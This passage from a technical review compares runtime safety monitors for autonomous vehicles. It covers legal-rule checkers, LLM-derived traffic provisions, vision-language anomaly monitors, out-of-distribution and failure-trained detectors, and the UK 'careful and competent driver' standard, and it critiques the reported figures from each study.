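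| Distance | Irrelevant lights that the monitor treated as relevant |
|---|---|
| 20–25 m | 1–2 |
| 10–20 m | 2–3 |
| Under 10 m | 3–4 |

When several lights of different colours are all classed as relevant, a monitor could brake a car that has a green light. These errors occurred in a simulation without the rain and fog that the researchers had hoped to include.

### Deriving the rules with a language model

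Experts wrote all the formulas described so far, which is slow. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that handwritten rule sets take too much work to build and maintain. Speed limits differ between cities, amendments take effect on particular dates, and whether a left turn is legal may depend on signals, road markings and right-of-way rules at once. The paper uses a language model to identify which provisions apply to a scene and what they require.

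They divided four Chinese traffic laws and one national standard into 310 provisions and built a list of 227 scenario tags, such as "T-intersection". For each provision, the language model Qwen3-8B decides which tags apply. The researchers left the model itself unchanged but trained a short prompt for each tag, made of learned numbers instead of words. If K is the set of tags attached to a provision and Q the set of tags that describe the current scene, the provision applies when

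K ⊆ Q

so every condition of the provision must be present in the scene.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without training | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 |
| Best baseline, which looks up an official document on scenario types | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 |
| Trained prompt for each tag | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 |

Without training, the model attached far too many tags, often tagging provisions that merely mentioned traffic lights as being about intersections. The trained prompts removed most of these errors, but about a quarter of the tags they produce are still wrong. In a monitor that relied on these tags, an extra tag would add a condition to K, so the provision would apply in too few scenes and the monitor would miss violations. A missing tag would make the provision apply in too many scenes and cause false alarms. Since recall is much higher than precision, missed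 violations look like the bigger risk.

The model then turns the applicable provisions into lists of what the car must do and must not do. Jian and colleagues compared these lists with ones written by hand for 896 types of scene, measuring word overlap on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The method scored 0.733 for mandatory actions and 0.772 for prohibited ones, about twice the best baseline scores (0.364 and 0.390). Word overlap is a weak test of a legal requirement, though, because a wrong speed limit or a missing exception may change only one or two words.

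The field test is more convincing. Jian and colleagues installed a monitor in 20 autonomous vehicles from research institutions at a national competition in China. The cars drove on real roads while a computer added virtual traffic. The monitor found that 17 of the 20 systems crossed lane markings illegally, for example by crossing double yellow lines or changing lanes over a solid white line. More than half failed to yield properly to emergency vehicles, to oncoming traffic at junctions without signals, or to pedestrians on marked crossings. Experts who reviewed the monitoring results judged them accurate.

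The researchers designed the 15 scenarios to induce violations, choosing situations where human drivers often break the law too. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often such systems break the law in ordinary traffic, and they don't directly measure how commercial robotaxis behave. They do show that a car can drive well enough to enter a national competition without reliably following basic rules. Jian and colleagues suspect that many systems treat other road users only as physical objects and don't represent who has priority. This is plausible, since a planner may represent an ambulance and a delivery van as similar boxes, but the monitor recorded only the cars' movements and couldn't confirm the cause.

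### The right rule applied to the wrong facts

A legal monitor doesn't depend on the planner, but it usually depends on the car's perception. If the perception software reports a red light as green, the monitor reports compliance while the car runs the light, because the red-light formula is automatically satisfied whenever the reported colour isn't red. The planner receives the same wrong colour, so the two components agree and neither can reveal the error.

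Smaller errors can also reverse a verdict. In the following-distance example, the 28-metre gap was 4.2 metres too short. If the car overestimates the leader's speed by 1.5 m/s, the calculated required gap falls to 27.4 metres and the robustness value becomes +0.6. The speed error makes the gap appear compliant, even though the formula and arithmetic are correct.

The published tests mostly avoid this problem. Sun and colleagues assume accurate sensor data, and Aniculaesei and Elhajji assume that the car correctly detects the change from green to amber. The motorway studies used positions measured from above by a drone, and in the Chinese field test the computer that generated the virtual traffic could supply its exact movements. These tests are good evidence that software can apply traffic rules quickly and consistently, but weak evidence about how often a monitor on an ordinary car would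 be correct. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* also treats reliable perception as a foundation of legal compliance, and describes an attack that makes a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A monitor that used the same network would check the car's speed instead of whether it stopped.

A second source of information would help, as it does for spoofed positions. Aniculaesei and Elhajji cite earlier work in which cars receive the phase and timing of traffic lights by radio. A monitor could compare that message with the colour the camera detects and flag any disagreement. This would work only at junctions equipped to transmit the message, and it would not help with pedestrians on a crossing, who transmit nothing.

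## Normal as what a sensible driver would do in context

A car is driving at the speed limit on a residential street when a child on the pavement breaks away from a parent and runs towards the road. Recorded driving contains plenty of running children, the perception software detects both people, their movements are physically plausible, and the car has broken no rule. A monitor built on any of the four standards described so far could classify this as normal, but a sensible driver would already be slowing down.

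The best argument for a fifth standard is that danger can depend on what a scene means. *SENSE-VAD* (Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz, 2026) points out that a child running away from a guardian can move at the same speed and along the same path as a child running towards one, so a detector that only measures motion can't tell them apart. Misreading a scene can also make a car react when it shouldn't, such as by braking on a fast road for a stop sign printed on a billboard.

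People handle both cases using general knowledge about children, parents and advertising. Researchers hope to get similar knowledge from vision-language models (VLMs), which learn from images and text together and can answer questions about a video.

### A vision-language model as a monitor

*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare et al., 2026) proposes running a VLM alongside the driving software and handing control to a fail-safe system when the VLM reports an anomaly. In the paper's video tests, the VLM receives five front-camera frames covering five seconds. In a typical prompt, it is told that it is an autonomous vehicle and asked whether the scene "violates normal driving expectations". It answers "Anomaly" or "Normal".

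The stored description of normal, M, is therefore a short phrase plus whatever the model learned about driving during training. The phrase doesn't list any expectations, so the model has to supply them.

The answer is so short because a VLM generates text piece by piece, which takes time. Without optimisation, the model (NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1-7B) needed about 25 seconds per frame. Faster software and lower numerical precision cut this to about half a second, so the monitor could run once or twice a second. A car moving at 20 metres a second travels about 10 metres before the result arrives. Runwal and colleagues consider this delay acceptable because hazards of this kind develop over seconds.

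The monitor was tested on clips from a practice site for the hazard perception part of the British driving theory test, with the model stored at three levels of numerical precision.

| Precision | Hazards caught, out of 66 | False alarms, out of 180 | Accuracy | Time per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 51 | 84 | 59.8% | 0.485 s |
| 8-bit | 50 | 81 | 60.6% | 0.787 s |
| 4-bit | 7 | 18 | 68.7% | 0.436 s |

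The 16-bit version flagged nearly half of the normal cases. The 4-bit version missed 59 of the 66 hazards and was the most accurate only because most cases were normal. A monitor that always output "Normal" would have been 73.2% accurate.

Runwal and colleagues aimed for at least 80% of flags to be correct and report reaching 82.8%. But that figure comes from a separate test on still images of roads, 79% of which showed damage, so a monitor that flagged every image would have scored 79%. On video, only 37.8% of the 16-bit version's flags were correct. The study makes a good case that a VLM can be fast enough for this job, but not that it is accurate enough. The monitor's recall also fell short of the 90% target, and Runwal and colleagues say it must not be the only safety layer until it reaches that target.

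### Judging the action instead of the scene

A monitor that evaluates only the scene may flag the printed stop sign even when the car correctly drives past it. If each flag triggered the fail-safe system, the monitor would interrupt good driving. Adejumo and colleagues avoid this by evaluating the scene and the car's action together.

One set of 112 scenarios includes 42 based on documented incidents, such as robotaxis interfering with fire crews. Each scenario takes a familiar object out of its usual setting and pairs the action of a driver who understands the context with the action of a system that doesn't. In one, a digital billboard at night shows a life-size car with glowing brake lights. The normal action is to hold speed, and the anomalous one is to brake.

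Their two-step monitor first shows the VLM up to 2.5 seconds of video, ending 2.5 seconds before the clip does, and asks what the driver should do. Other software estimates the car's speed and heading and puts its motion into one of five classes. The VLM receives this as a sentence, for example that the car slowed from about 45 mph to a complete stop, and applies a fixed rule:

| Action the scene requires | Motion that counts as normal |
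|---|---|
| Continue or slow | Continued or slowed |
| Stop | Stopped or waited |
| Wait | Waited |

Any other combination is an anomaly. Anyone can check this rule, which is an advantage over a one-word verdict, but the rule is crude. A car that slows sharply for the billboard counts as normal as long as it doesn't stop. The fifth motion class, "moved off", doesn't appear in the table, so the rule flags any car that pulls away, even when the scene requires it. The rule also ignores the car's path, so a car that slows and steers round the fallen tree belongs to the same class as one that slows and hits it.

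The two-step monitor made fewer errors overall than the one-step version, and most of its errors probably arose in the first step. When the VLM got the required action right, it applied the rule correctly in 180 of 181 cases. Half of the 42 errors in one variant came from one family of scenes with murals painted on the road.

The VLM also did worse on new kinds of scene than on new examples of familiar ones. After Adejumo and colleagues trained it further on some of the clips, it reached 93.6% accuracy when the training and test clips shared scenarios, but only 73.6% when they didn't. The second figure matters more for a monitor meant to interpret situations it wasn't prepared for.

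Speed is the other obstacle. The variant the researchers timed took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor. A car at 20 metres a second would travel more than 900 metres in that time. The method also evaluates what the car has already done. Applying the same comparison to a planned path could give a warning in time to act on it, but Adejumo and colleagues haven't tested that.

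A scene may also have more than one sensible response, so in *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) give each of 21 types of hazard a set of acceptable responses, such as stopping, yielding, or going round if there is room. They edited hazards into real street images and asked a VLM to choose one of five strategies. It chose an acceptable strategy in 51.86% of cases and one that was not cautious enough in 45.53%. When a second VLM first wrote a short record of the hazard and a recommended strategy, the share of acceptable choices rose to 70.71%. Adejumo and colleagues' monitor was also weakest on failures to react to a real hazard, which are the errors most likely to hurt someone.

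### Fifteen socially defined anomalies

Nguyen and colleagues built SENSE-VAD, a set of 108 video clips, to test whether detectors can identify relationships between people. Its 15 anomaly classes include a child running from a guardian, a kidnapping, a police chase, a person being carried, an abandoned bag and a dog leaving its owner. Most of the clips come from a driving simulator. Each class has a matching normal clip in the same setting, such as a child walking calmly beside a guardian, so that a detector can't succeed by recognising the street.

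None of the 11 detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested did well. The best reached an AUROC of only 0.572, and it used no language model. The six that used vision-language or language models scored between 0.396 and 0.508. Some of this may be because Nguyen and colleagues rescaled the scores within each clip, as in the earlier work that Ji and colleagues criticised. That gives even a completely normal clip a frame with the maximum score, and 16 of the 60 test clips were normal.

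A second experiment avoids that problem. Nguyen and colleagues tested a small VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 220 anomalous frames and 80 normal ones. They asked it four questions about the frames and counted how often its answers indicated an anomaly.

| Question | Anomalous frames flagged | Normal frames flagged |
|---|---|---|
| What are the important objects? | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| What will each road user do next? | 27.3% | 42.5% |
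| What should the car do, and why? | 63.6% | 81.2% |
| Is anything dangerous or unusual? | 100% | 100% |

The model reported danger in every frame when the question mentioned danger. On average it flagged 67.6% of anomalous frames and 76.2% of normal ones, so its flags didn't separate the two. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that better prompts alone can't fix this. Testing four questions on one small model seems too little to establish that, and a larger model might do better, though probably more slowly.

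To find out whether results from simulation carry over to real streets, they also filmed four anomalous and two normal clips from a moving car or motorcycle, with adult volunteers acting out the anomalies. They mixed these clips into the test set without reporting a separate score, so the results don't show how well any detector transfers, and six clips would be too few to measure that.

SENSE-VAD labels scenes but not how the car should respond to them. A bag abandoned by the road is labelled an anomaly even if the car should drive past it, so a car whose detector had a perfect score would still need another component to decide what to do.

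### The careful and competent driver in UK law

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a standard similar to the sensible driver. It requires the government to write safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, this was already the legal benchmark for judging whether a person is driving safely.

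The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, contains a draft of the principles. The draft sets the minimum standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers. That is higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are distracted or drunk. The ten principles cover matters such as anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and taking care around vulnerable road users.

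Some of them use other standards of normal. The first requires vehicles to follow traffic law and the Highway Code, and the ninth requires them to stay within the limits they were designed for. The tenth allows comparisons with recorded human driving only if the drivers are representative enough of British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. A developer who followed it would have to decide which drivers to leave out before using ordinary traffic as the benchmark.

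The department prefers to assess behaviour and decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early deployments will be too small to give statistically reliable figures, and collision counts arrive too late to inform the decision on whether to authorise a vehicle. Two British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, and the Dutch vehicle authority defines its "careful and competent driver" as someone good enough to enter the training programme for examiners. A United Nations regulation that may come into force in early 2027 uses almost the same phrase.

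The standard doesn't yet govern any authorisations. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. MPs debated the rules on 25 November. Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, still describes the principles as a draft and reports that the transport minister Justin Madders confirmed that vehicles in use would continue to be monitored.

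Even when the Act takes effect, it won't specify what a runtime monitor should flag. Ministers will use the principles to decide whether to authorise a vehicle and to review the whole fleet each year, while a monitor has to evaluate one scene at a time. The department does suggest that the same list of behaviours could help assess a particular collision afterwards.

### Whose judgement supplies the labels

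People who accept the phrase "careful and competent" may still disagree about what it means. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Participants generally supported the benchmark, but one complained that there were "15 different opinions about what it means". Most of the drivers thought that most people on British roads already met it, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester thought so.

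Participants also judged incidents harshly, often assuming that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. If people who reasoned this way labelled the data for a monitor, almost any crash could count as proof of abnormal driving, much as it does when a developer defines anomalies by their outcomes.

The labels in the research datasets come from far fewer people. Adejumo and colleagues took theirs from the scenarios they had written, and Nguyen and colleagues collected all their data with a labmate and no outside annotators. Luo and colleagues had a VLM review their edited scenes, then checked 168 of the scenes it had approved and agreed with 163 (97%). That rate is encouraging, but approving a scene that has already passed review is easier than reaching the same judgement independently. The rate also doesn't measure how often two careful drivers would choose the same response.

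A VLM can also give different verdicts on the same scene. Runwal and colleagues ran the same model on the same videos at 4-bit and 16-bit precision, and one version caught 7 hazards while the other caught 51. In Adejumo and colleagues' tests, changing only the random seed moved the two-step monitor's score between 64 and 68 out of 80. The wording of the prompt had a larger effect. An instruction to distinguish real hazards from pictures of them raised the one-step monitor's accuracy from 62.1% to 74.5%, a larger gain than adding the second step produced. The researchers chose that instruction from more than 30 versions tried on the same clips, so it may help less on new ones. Fixing the model, prompt, precision and seed could make the verdicts repeatable, but it wouldn't make them correct.

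Reasonable people can disagree about whether a vehicle behaved normally. Nguyen and colleagues describe a public video in which a scooter rider drifts towards the kerb, loses balance and falls into the road. A commercial autonomous vehicle behind the rider swerves into the next lane and avoids a collision. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an attentive driver might have slowed when the rider began to drift. Another driver could reasonably call the swerve excellent driving, and no formula or measurement can settle the disagreement.

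To contest a verdict like that, a person needs the reasons for it, which Adejumo and colleagues' monitor can provide. In the billboard example, it wrote of the stop sign, "Since it is only an image, it commands no action." An engineer can disagree with that sentence, although a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its verdict. Runwal and colleagues removed explanations to get an answer in half a second, so their monitor gives an engineer only the word "Anomaly" to dispute. The draft British principles don't require explanations, because the Department for Transport thinks other parts of the regulations can deal with explainability better.

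## Whether unfamiliar inputs predict failures

If a car's software was trained only on dry roads, a detector that uses recorded driving as its standard should flag snow, whether or not the software can handle it. Developers who use such a detector as a safety check expect errors to accompany unfamiliar inputs often enough to make the flags useful warnings. Critics reply that software handles many unfamiliar inputs correctly and that many of its errors occur on ordinary ones.

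There is some evidence that unfamiliar inputs predict failures. Stocco and Tonella's original autoencoder, trained only on sunny laps, gave a three-second warning of about two thirds of the failures that rain caused. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) is based on a similar idea, that a high uncertainty score indicates conditions the car doesn't support. In its simulated tests, deep ensembles, which measure disagreement among several separately trained networks, detected most misbehaviours with no false alarms.

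Later experiments mostly support the critics, but an unfamiliar input still seems to be a useful warning when a disturbance is severe enough to ruin the model's output.

### A perfect detector of unfamiliar images

The dispute in its present form began with image-classification experiments by Guérin and colleagues. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three of the nine contained new classes of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to make a network fail. They ran the resulting 27 test sets on two network designs with six monitors.

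They also simulated a perfect OOD detector. Since they knew where each image came from, they could reject every unfamiliar image, accept every familiar one, and count how many of the network's errors this caught. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the median recall was below 0.93, so the detector typically missed more than 7% of the errors. It missed more on altered images and attacks.

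The missed errors were familiar images that the network got wrong. For new classes the arithmetic is simple, because the network can't be right about any unfamiliar image. If u is the share of images that are unfamiliar and e is the network's error rate on familiar ones, then

recall = u / (u + (1 − u)e)

With e = 8% and equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, recall is 0.926. If only one image in a hundred is unfamiliar, which is closer to ordinary driving, recall falls to 0.11 because nearly all the errors now occur on familiar images. At that ratio, reducing e to 0.1% raises recall to 0.91. The value of an unfamiliarity warning therefore depends heavily on how accurate the model already is on familiar data, which is probably the defenders' best argument.

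The perfect detector also rejected many altered images that the network had classified correctly. (This can't happen with new classes.)

When Guérin and colleagues compared real monitors, the ranking depended on whether a correct flag meant a network error or an unfamiliar image. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest boxes that contain the features of the training images and rejects any input whose features fall outside them. It clearly had the highest recall for network errors, but not for unfamiliar images. A developer who wanted to catch errors could easily choose the wrong monitor by relying on scores for detecting unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), images.

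Guérin and colleagues then tested their advice to leave misclassified training images out of the monitor's stored description of normal. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but these tended to lie far from the rest and stretched the boxes. Removing such images raised the mean recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77, while mean precision stayed at 0.68. The gain was small but consistent across the test sets, and removing the images takes very little extra work.

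### Three monitors for runway detection

Dario and colleagues compared the standards on a task closer to real use, the runway-detection software described earlier. They used three measures, each a share of all the images tested:

| | Monitor rejects the image | Monitor accepts the image |
|---|---|---|
| Model is wrong | Safety gain | Residual hazard |
| Model is right | Availability cost | Correct output used |

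Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate without a monitor. A monitor that rejected everything would have no residual hazard, but its availability cost would equal the model's accuracy.

The ODD monitor was the earlier check on the aircraft's position and attitude. The OOD monitor measured four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejected the image if any value was extreme compared with the training images. The OMS monitor drew boxes around the internal features of correct detections, much like Outside-the-Box.

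The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The model was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The last column below is calculated from the others by dividing safety gain by all rejections.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
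| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

The three monitors have similar safety gains but differ in how often their rejections are right. The model is wrong on about 20% of images, so if a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of its rejections would be right. The ODD and OOD monitors did only slightly better than that. The OMS monitor did nearly twice as well, and it reduced availability by less than half as much as they did.

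Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, since combining them gives nearly the sum of their separate gains. The monitors catch partly different errors. All three together caught 0.097, compared with 0.127 if there had been no overlap. But monitors that rejected images at random would also catch mostly different errors, so this is weak evidence that each standard detects a different kind of failure. The combination caught 48% of the model's errors but also rejected 39% of its correct answers, leaving availability that Dario and colleagues consider too low for a safety-critical system.

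### When the image itself is damaged

A second experiment shows the difference between the standards much more clearly. Dario and colleagues corrupted the same images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. They left out the ODD monitor, which can't detect damage to an image. Four of the fifteen conditions show the range of results.

| Corruption | Model's error rate | OOD safety gain | OOD availability cost | OMS safety gain | OMS availability cost |
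|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Heavy fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Heavy random noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

Under heavy noise, the OOD monitor caught every error, while the OMS monitor caught about 6%. Dario and colleagues explain that the OMS monitor depends on the model's internal features, so a corruption that disturbs the model can disturb the monitor too. This is a weakness of the competence standard in practice, and a monitor that uses only the image doesn't have it.

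However, the OOD monitor achieved this by rejecting every image, as it did in five of the fifteen conditions. That is sensible when noise makes the model wrong four times out of five. The monitor did poorly in heavy fog, where the model was still right on 71% of images and the monitor rejected 94% of those correct answers. Dario and colleagues accept such rejections of correct answers because these corruptions are relatively rare. That seems fair for a failing camera, but less so for a car in a foggy region, where the monitor could reject nearly every image for a whole journey.

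The test also suits this particular OOD monitor. Brightening an image changes its brightness, blurring removes edges, and noise raises entropy, all of which the monitor measures. A strange object in a well-exposed photograph might hardly change these properties. The OOD monitor mostly missed medium frosted blur, and there the OMS monitor caught slightly more errors at a lower cost.

So the better standard depends on the disturbance. Checking the image works well when the whole image is badly damaged, but if the image is ordinary and the model is still wrong, checking the model works better. Both monitors were deliberately simple, and more sophisticated ones might give different results. The experiment also used one small network on synthetic images and scored each image separately.

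### Lane maps and planned paths

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) studied the same question in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, using recorded drives and two networks. LaneSegNet maps nearby lanes from camera images, and VAD plans the car's path. For each network, they fitted a probability distribution to its internal features on the training data and used low probability as a measure of unfamiliarity. They also trained classifiers on examples of failure.

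A map counted as a failure if its lanes were an average of more than half a metre from the true ones. A plan counted as a failure if it differed from the human driver's path by an average of more than 2 metres over three seconds, or if it led to a collision that the human's path avoided.

| Information used by the monitor | AUROC for map failures | AUROC for planning failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity of camera features | 0.679 | 0.500 |
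| Unfamiliarity of features in a bird's-eye view | 0.729 | 0.526 |
| Internal features, with training on failures | 0.780 | 0.844 |
| The network's output, with training on failures (for VAD, also the car's motion and route command) | 0.825 | 0.900 |

Unfamiliarity predicted bad maps moderately well and bad plans essentially not at all. This may be because mapping depends mostly on what the scene looks like, while a plan can go wrong even in a scene that looks ordinary.

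Defining a planning failure as disagreement with a human driver is questionable, because many of the plans that disagreed may have been safe. Much of the disagreement concerned speed or timing. After three seconds, 79% of plans were more than a metre ahead of or behind the human, while 31.5% were more than a metre to one side. When Advani and colleagues instead defined failure as coming within a metre of another road user, even the output-based classifier reached an AUROC of only 0.703. The plans also never controlled a real or simulated car, so these results can't show which errors would have led to a crash.

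Another defence of the data standard is that a low score may mean the detector failed to recognise unfamiliar scenes, not that such scenes are harmless. Li and colleagues found that distance-based detectors improved by more than 10 percentage points of AUROC when they used only the features that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images. But choosing those features required examples of the unfamiliar images, and features chosen for one unfamiliar dataset worked worse on others. A fairer test of the data standard therefore needs scenes that researchers already know to be unfamiliar.

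### Driving with one thing changed

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) provides such a test in the CARLA simulator, using 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a change that was absent from the driving systems' training data, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The tests are closed-loop, which means that the system drives the simulated car and its actions affect what it encounters next.

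These success rates let us repeat Guérin and colleagues' thought experiment for driving. A perfect detector would flag every changed route and no familiar one. The last column gives the share of all failures that it would catch.

| Driving system | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Failures caught by a perfect unfamiliarity flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 74% |
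| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 68% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 64% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 60% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 53% |

Flagging half the routes at random would catch 50% of failures. A detector that perfectly identified what is unfamiliar would catch only slightly more. For the four strongest systems, more than half of its flags would be on routes that the car completed successfully.

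How much performance fell depended heavily on what had changed. Gerstenecker and colleagues combined success rate with a driving score and averaged the results for the four strongest systems. The combined score fell by 7% when the car had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, and by 54% when the car needed an unfamiliar kind of behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. When the road was blocked by a wall, usually one printed with a photograph of a road, all four systems' scores fell from around 100 to 0.

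Some of the failures would be hard to detect by looking for strange content. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0 at one set of roadworks after the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign, although nothing new had appeared in the scene. In another test, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road and planned to drive into it at full speed. A monitor that checked only the perception model would have found no error there, so a competence monitor also has to cover the planner.

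Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, report a case that is kinder to the data standard. They trained networks to drive on dry rural roads on summer days, then changed the setting, season, weather, time of day or type of road user in a simulator built from real recordings. A standard convolutional network, a vision transformer and a transformer that used features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained model, all completed every familiar episode. All their failures therefore occurred in unfamiliar conditions, and a perfect unfamiliarity flag would miss none of them. (Each episode lasted less than seven seconds, which makes a perfect record easier to achieve.)

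But how often that flag would be a false alarm varies widely between the three. In unfamiliar conditions, the convolutional network still succeeded 40.4% of the time, the plain transformer 57.2% and the BLIP-2 version 88.5%. The flag would therefore be wrong nearly nine times in ten for the BLIP-2 version, but less than half the time for the convolutional network. However, the BLIP-2 version needs more than two seconds per decision, so it couldn't drive a real car.

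The amount of unfamiliarity did not reliably predict failure either. Across the networks, changing day to night or countryside to town each reduced success by about 31%, and making both changes together reduced it by slightly less, 29%. Rain reduced it by 7%. The BLIP-2 version succeeded 89.0% of the time with one change, 87.6% with two and 89.8% with three. If a detector's score rose with every additional change, it would reflect real changes in the scene but have little relation to this network's chance of failing.

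Drone simulations provide similar evidence for monitors that track behaviour instead of images. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) simulated more than 5,000 flights around obstacles and looked for inconsistent or erratic steering commands. Depending on the dataset, 64–89% of unsafe states followed such commands, and 50–74% of erratic decisions led to an unsafe state. The study's autoencoder detected erratic behaviour with up to 96% precision, but predicted danger with at most 74% precision. It was still useful as an early warning, because its first flag came on average about 46 seconds before the drone was within a metre of an obstacle. It couldn't help when the drone flew smoothly but much too close to an obstacle.

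### Training the monitor on failures

If unfamiliarity does not reliably predict failure, a developer can train a monitor to predict failure directly. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* for planners that turn camera images into a path. The monitor's inputs are the planner's internal representations of its plan and of nearby road users, and the road users' predicted positions relative to the planned path. It learns from past plans and whether each would have led to a collision.

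The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.872 in a simulator that recreates real streets and adds vehicles on a collision course. A general uncertainty score, based on switching off random parts of the network, reached 0.504, about chance level. Other uncertainty scores have done better on other planners. In *Centaur* (2025), the best one identified 62.8% of the cases in which a planner's driving score was zero.

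Xiong and colleagues then made the car brake to a standstill whenever the predicted risk crossed a threshold, which reduced the collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. A hand-written rule that checked whether the planned path overlapped another road user's predicted position reduced the original rate to 33.3%, so much of the benefit came from a simple consistency check. The learned monitor's clearest advantage over the rule was against vehicles approaching head-on, where it reduced the collision rate from 85.2% to 55.6% and the rule reduced it only to 81.6%.

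This is the strongest closed-loop result for the competence standard, but nearly every scenario called for evasive action, so needless braking had almost no effect on the result. The monitor also misses some of the hazards that the planner misses. In tests on recorded drives with four planners, between 10.6% and 20.7% of collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected, and a simpler version of the monitor caught a smaller share of these than of other collisions at the same false-alarm rate.

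This kind of monitor also has to learn from examples of failure. Xiong and colleagues tested theirs on new scenes, but the failures were collisions like those in its training data. When nobody has recorded a type of failure yet, a developer may have little except the unfamiliarity of the input to predict it from.

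## Whether unlawful driving is abnormal when most drivers do it

Recorded driving can also conflict with traffic law. If most drivers break a rule, a detector trained on their driving treats the violation as normal, while a monitor based on the law flags most drivers. In the check of German motorway rules, only 36.56% of vehicles complied with all eight. A Chinese study found even lower compliance with two rules, and used common practice to interpret some of the vaguer ones.

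### Chinese traffic law on congested motorways

*Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that gives regulators evidence of violations and warns the driving software about them. It checks only what vehicles have already done. The chapter of China's road safety regulations that covers driving has 49 articles, 25 of which concern how motor vehicles move. Yu and colleagues split those 25 into 93 smaller rules and tested the monitor on six articles.

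They write each rule as a trigger followed by a judgment. For following distance, the rule is roughly

on a main motorway lane ∧ vehicle ahead ∧ speed below 100 km/h ⇒ gap above 50 m

A wrong trigger makes the monitor report a violation that didn't happen, such as an illegal left turn at a junction where left turns are allowed. The triggers also form a hierarchy. Overtaking involves two lane changes, and each lane change involves some time on a lane line. If the car isn't touching a line, the monitor can save computing time by skipping the rules on lane changes and overtaking.

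The researchers ran the monitor on two sets of drone recordings, treating each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle. One set covers about five hours of traffic on four Chinese motorways, many of them congested, and contains 53,761 vehicle tracks. The other covers about 16 hours at four city junctions.

| Rule | Cases checked | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Keep within the speed limits, including the minimum | 18,953 | 95.06% |
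| Keep the required following distance | 18,261 | 84.46% |
| Don't impede others when changing lanes | 3,729 | 19.25% |
| Obey traffic lights | 12,994 | 9.91% |
| Don't drive on the lane line | 4,181 | 4.04% |
| Don't interfere with oncoming traffic when turning left | 5,467 | 1.85% |

The 95% in the first figure includes drivers who were going too slowly. Where a motorway has two lanes in each direction, article 78 sets a minimum speed of 100 km/h for the left lane unless a sign gives another limit. Yu and colleagues attribute the high violation rates for speed and distance to congestion, which kept most vehicles from reaching the minimum speed or leaving a 50-metre gap.

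Vehicle 9629 broke both rules. It was travelling at 55.5 km/h where the minimum was 100, and it was 19.7 metres behind the vehicle ahead instead of the required 50. At that speed, the gap was about 1.3 seconds. The German safe-distance formula, with the lenient assumptions described earlier, would require only about 5 metres if both vehicles were moving at the same speed.

The driver had no obvious better option. Speeding up to 100 km/h would have caused a collision within seconds. Dropping back would have corrected the following distance, but other drivers would probably have moved into the space. At 55.5 km/h, a lane of five-metre cars would carry about 1,000 cars an hour with 50-metre gaps, compared with about 2,200 with the gap this driver kept. A detector trained on this traffic would classify vehicle 9629's driving as normal, and most sensible drivers would probably agree.

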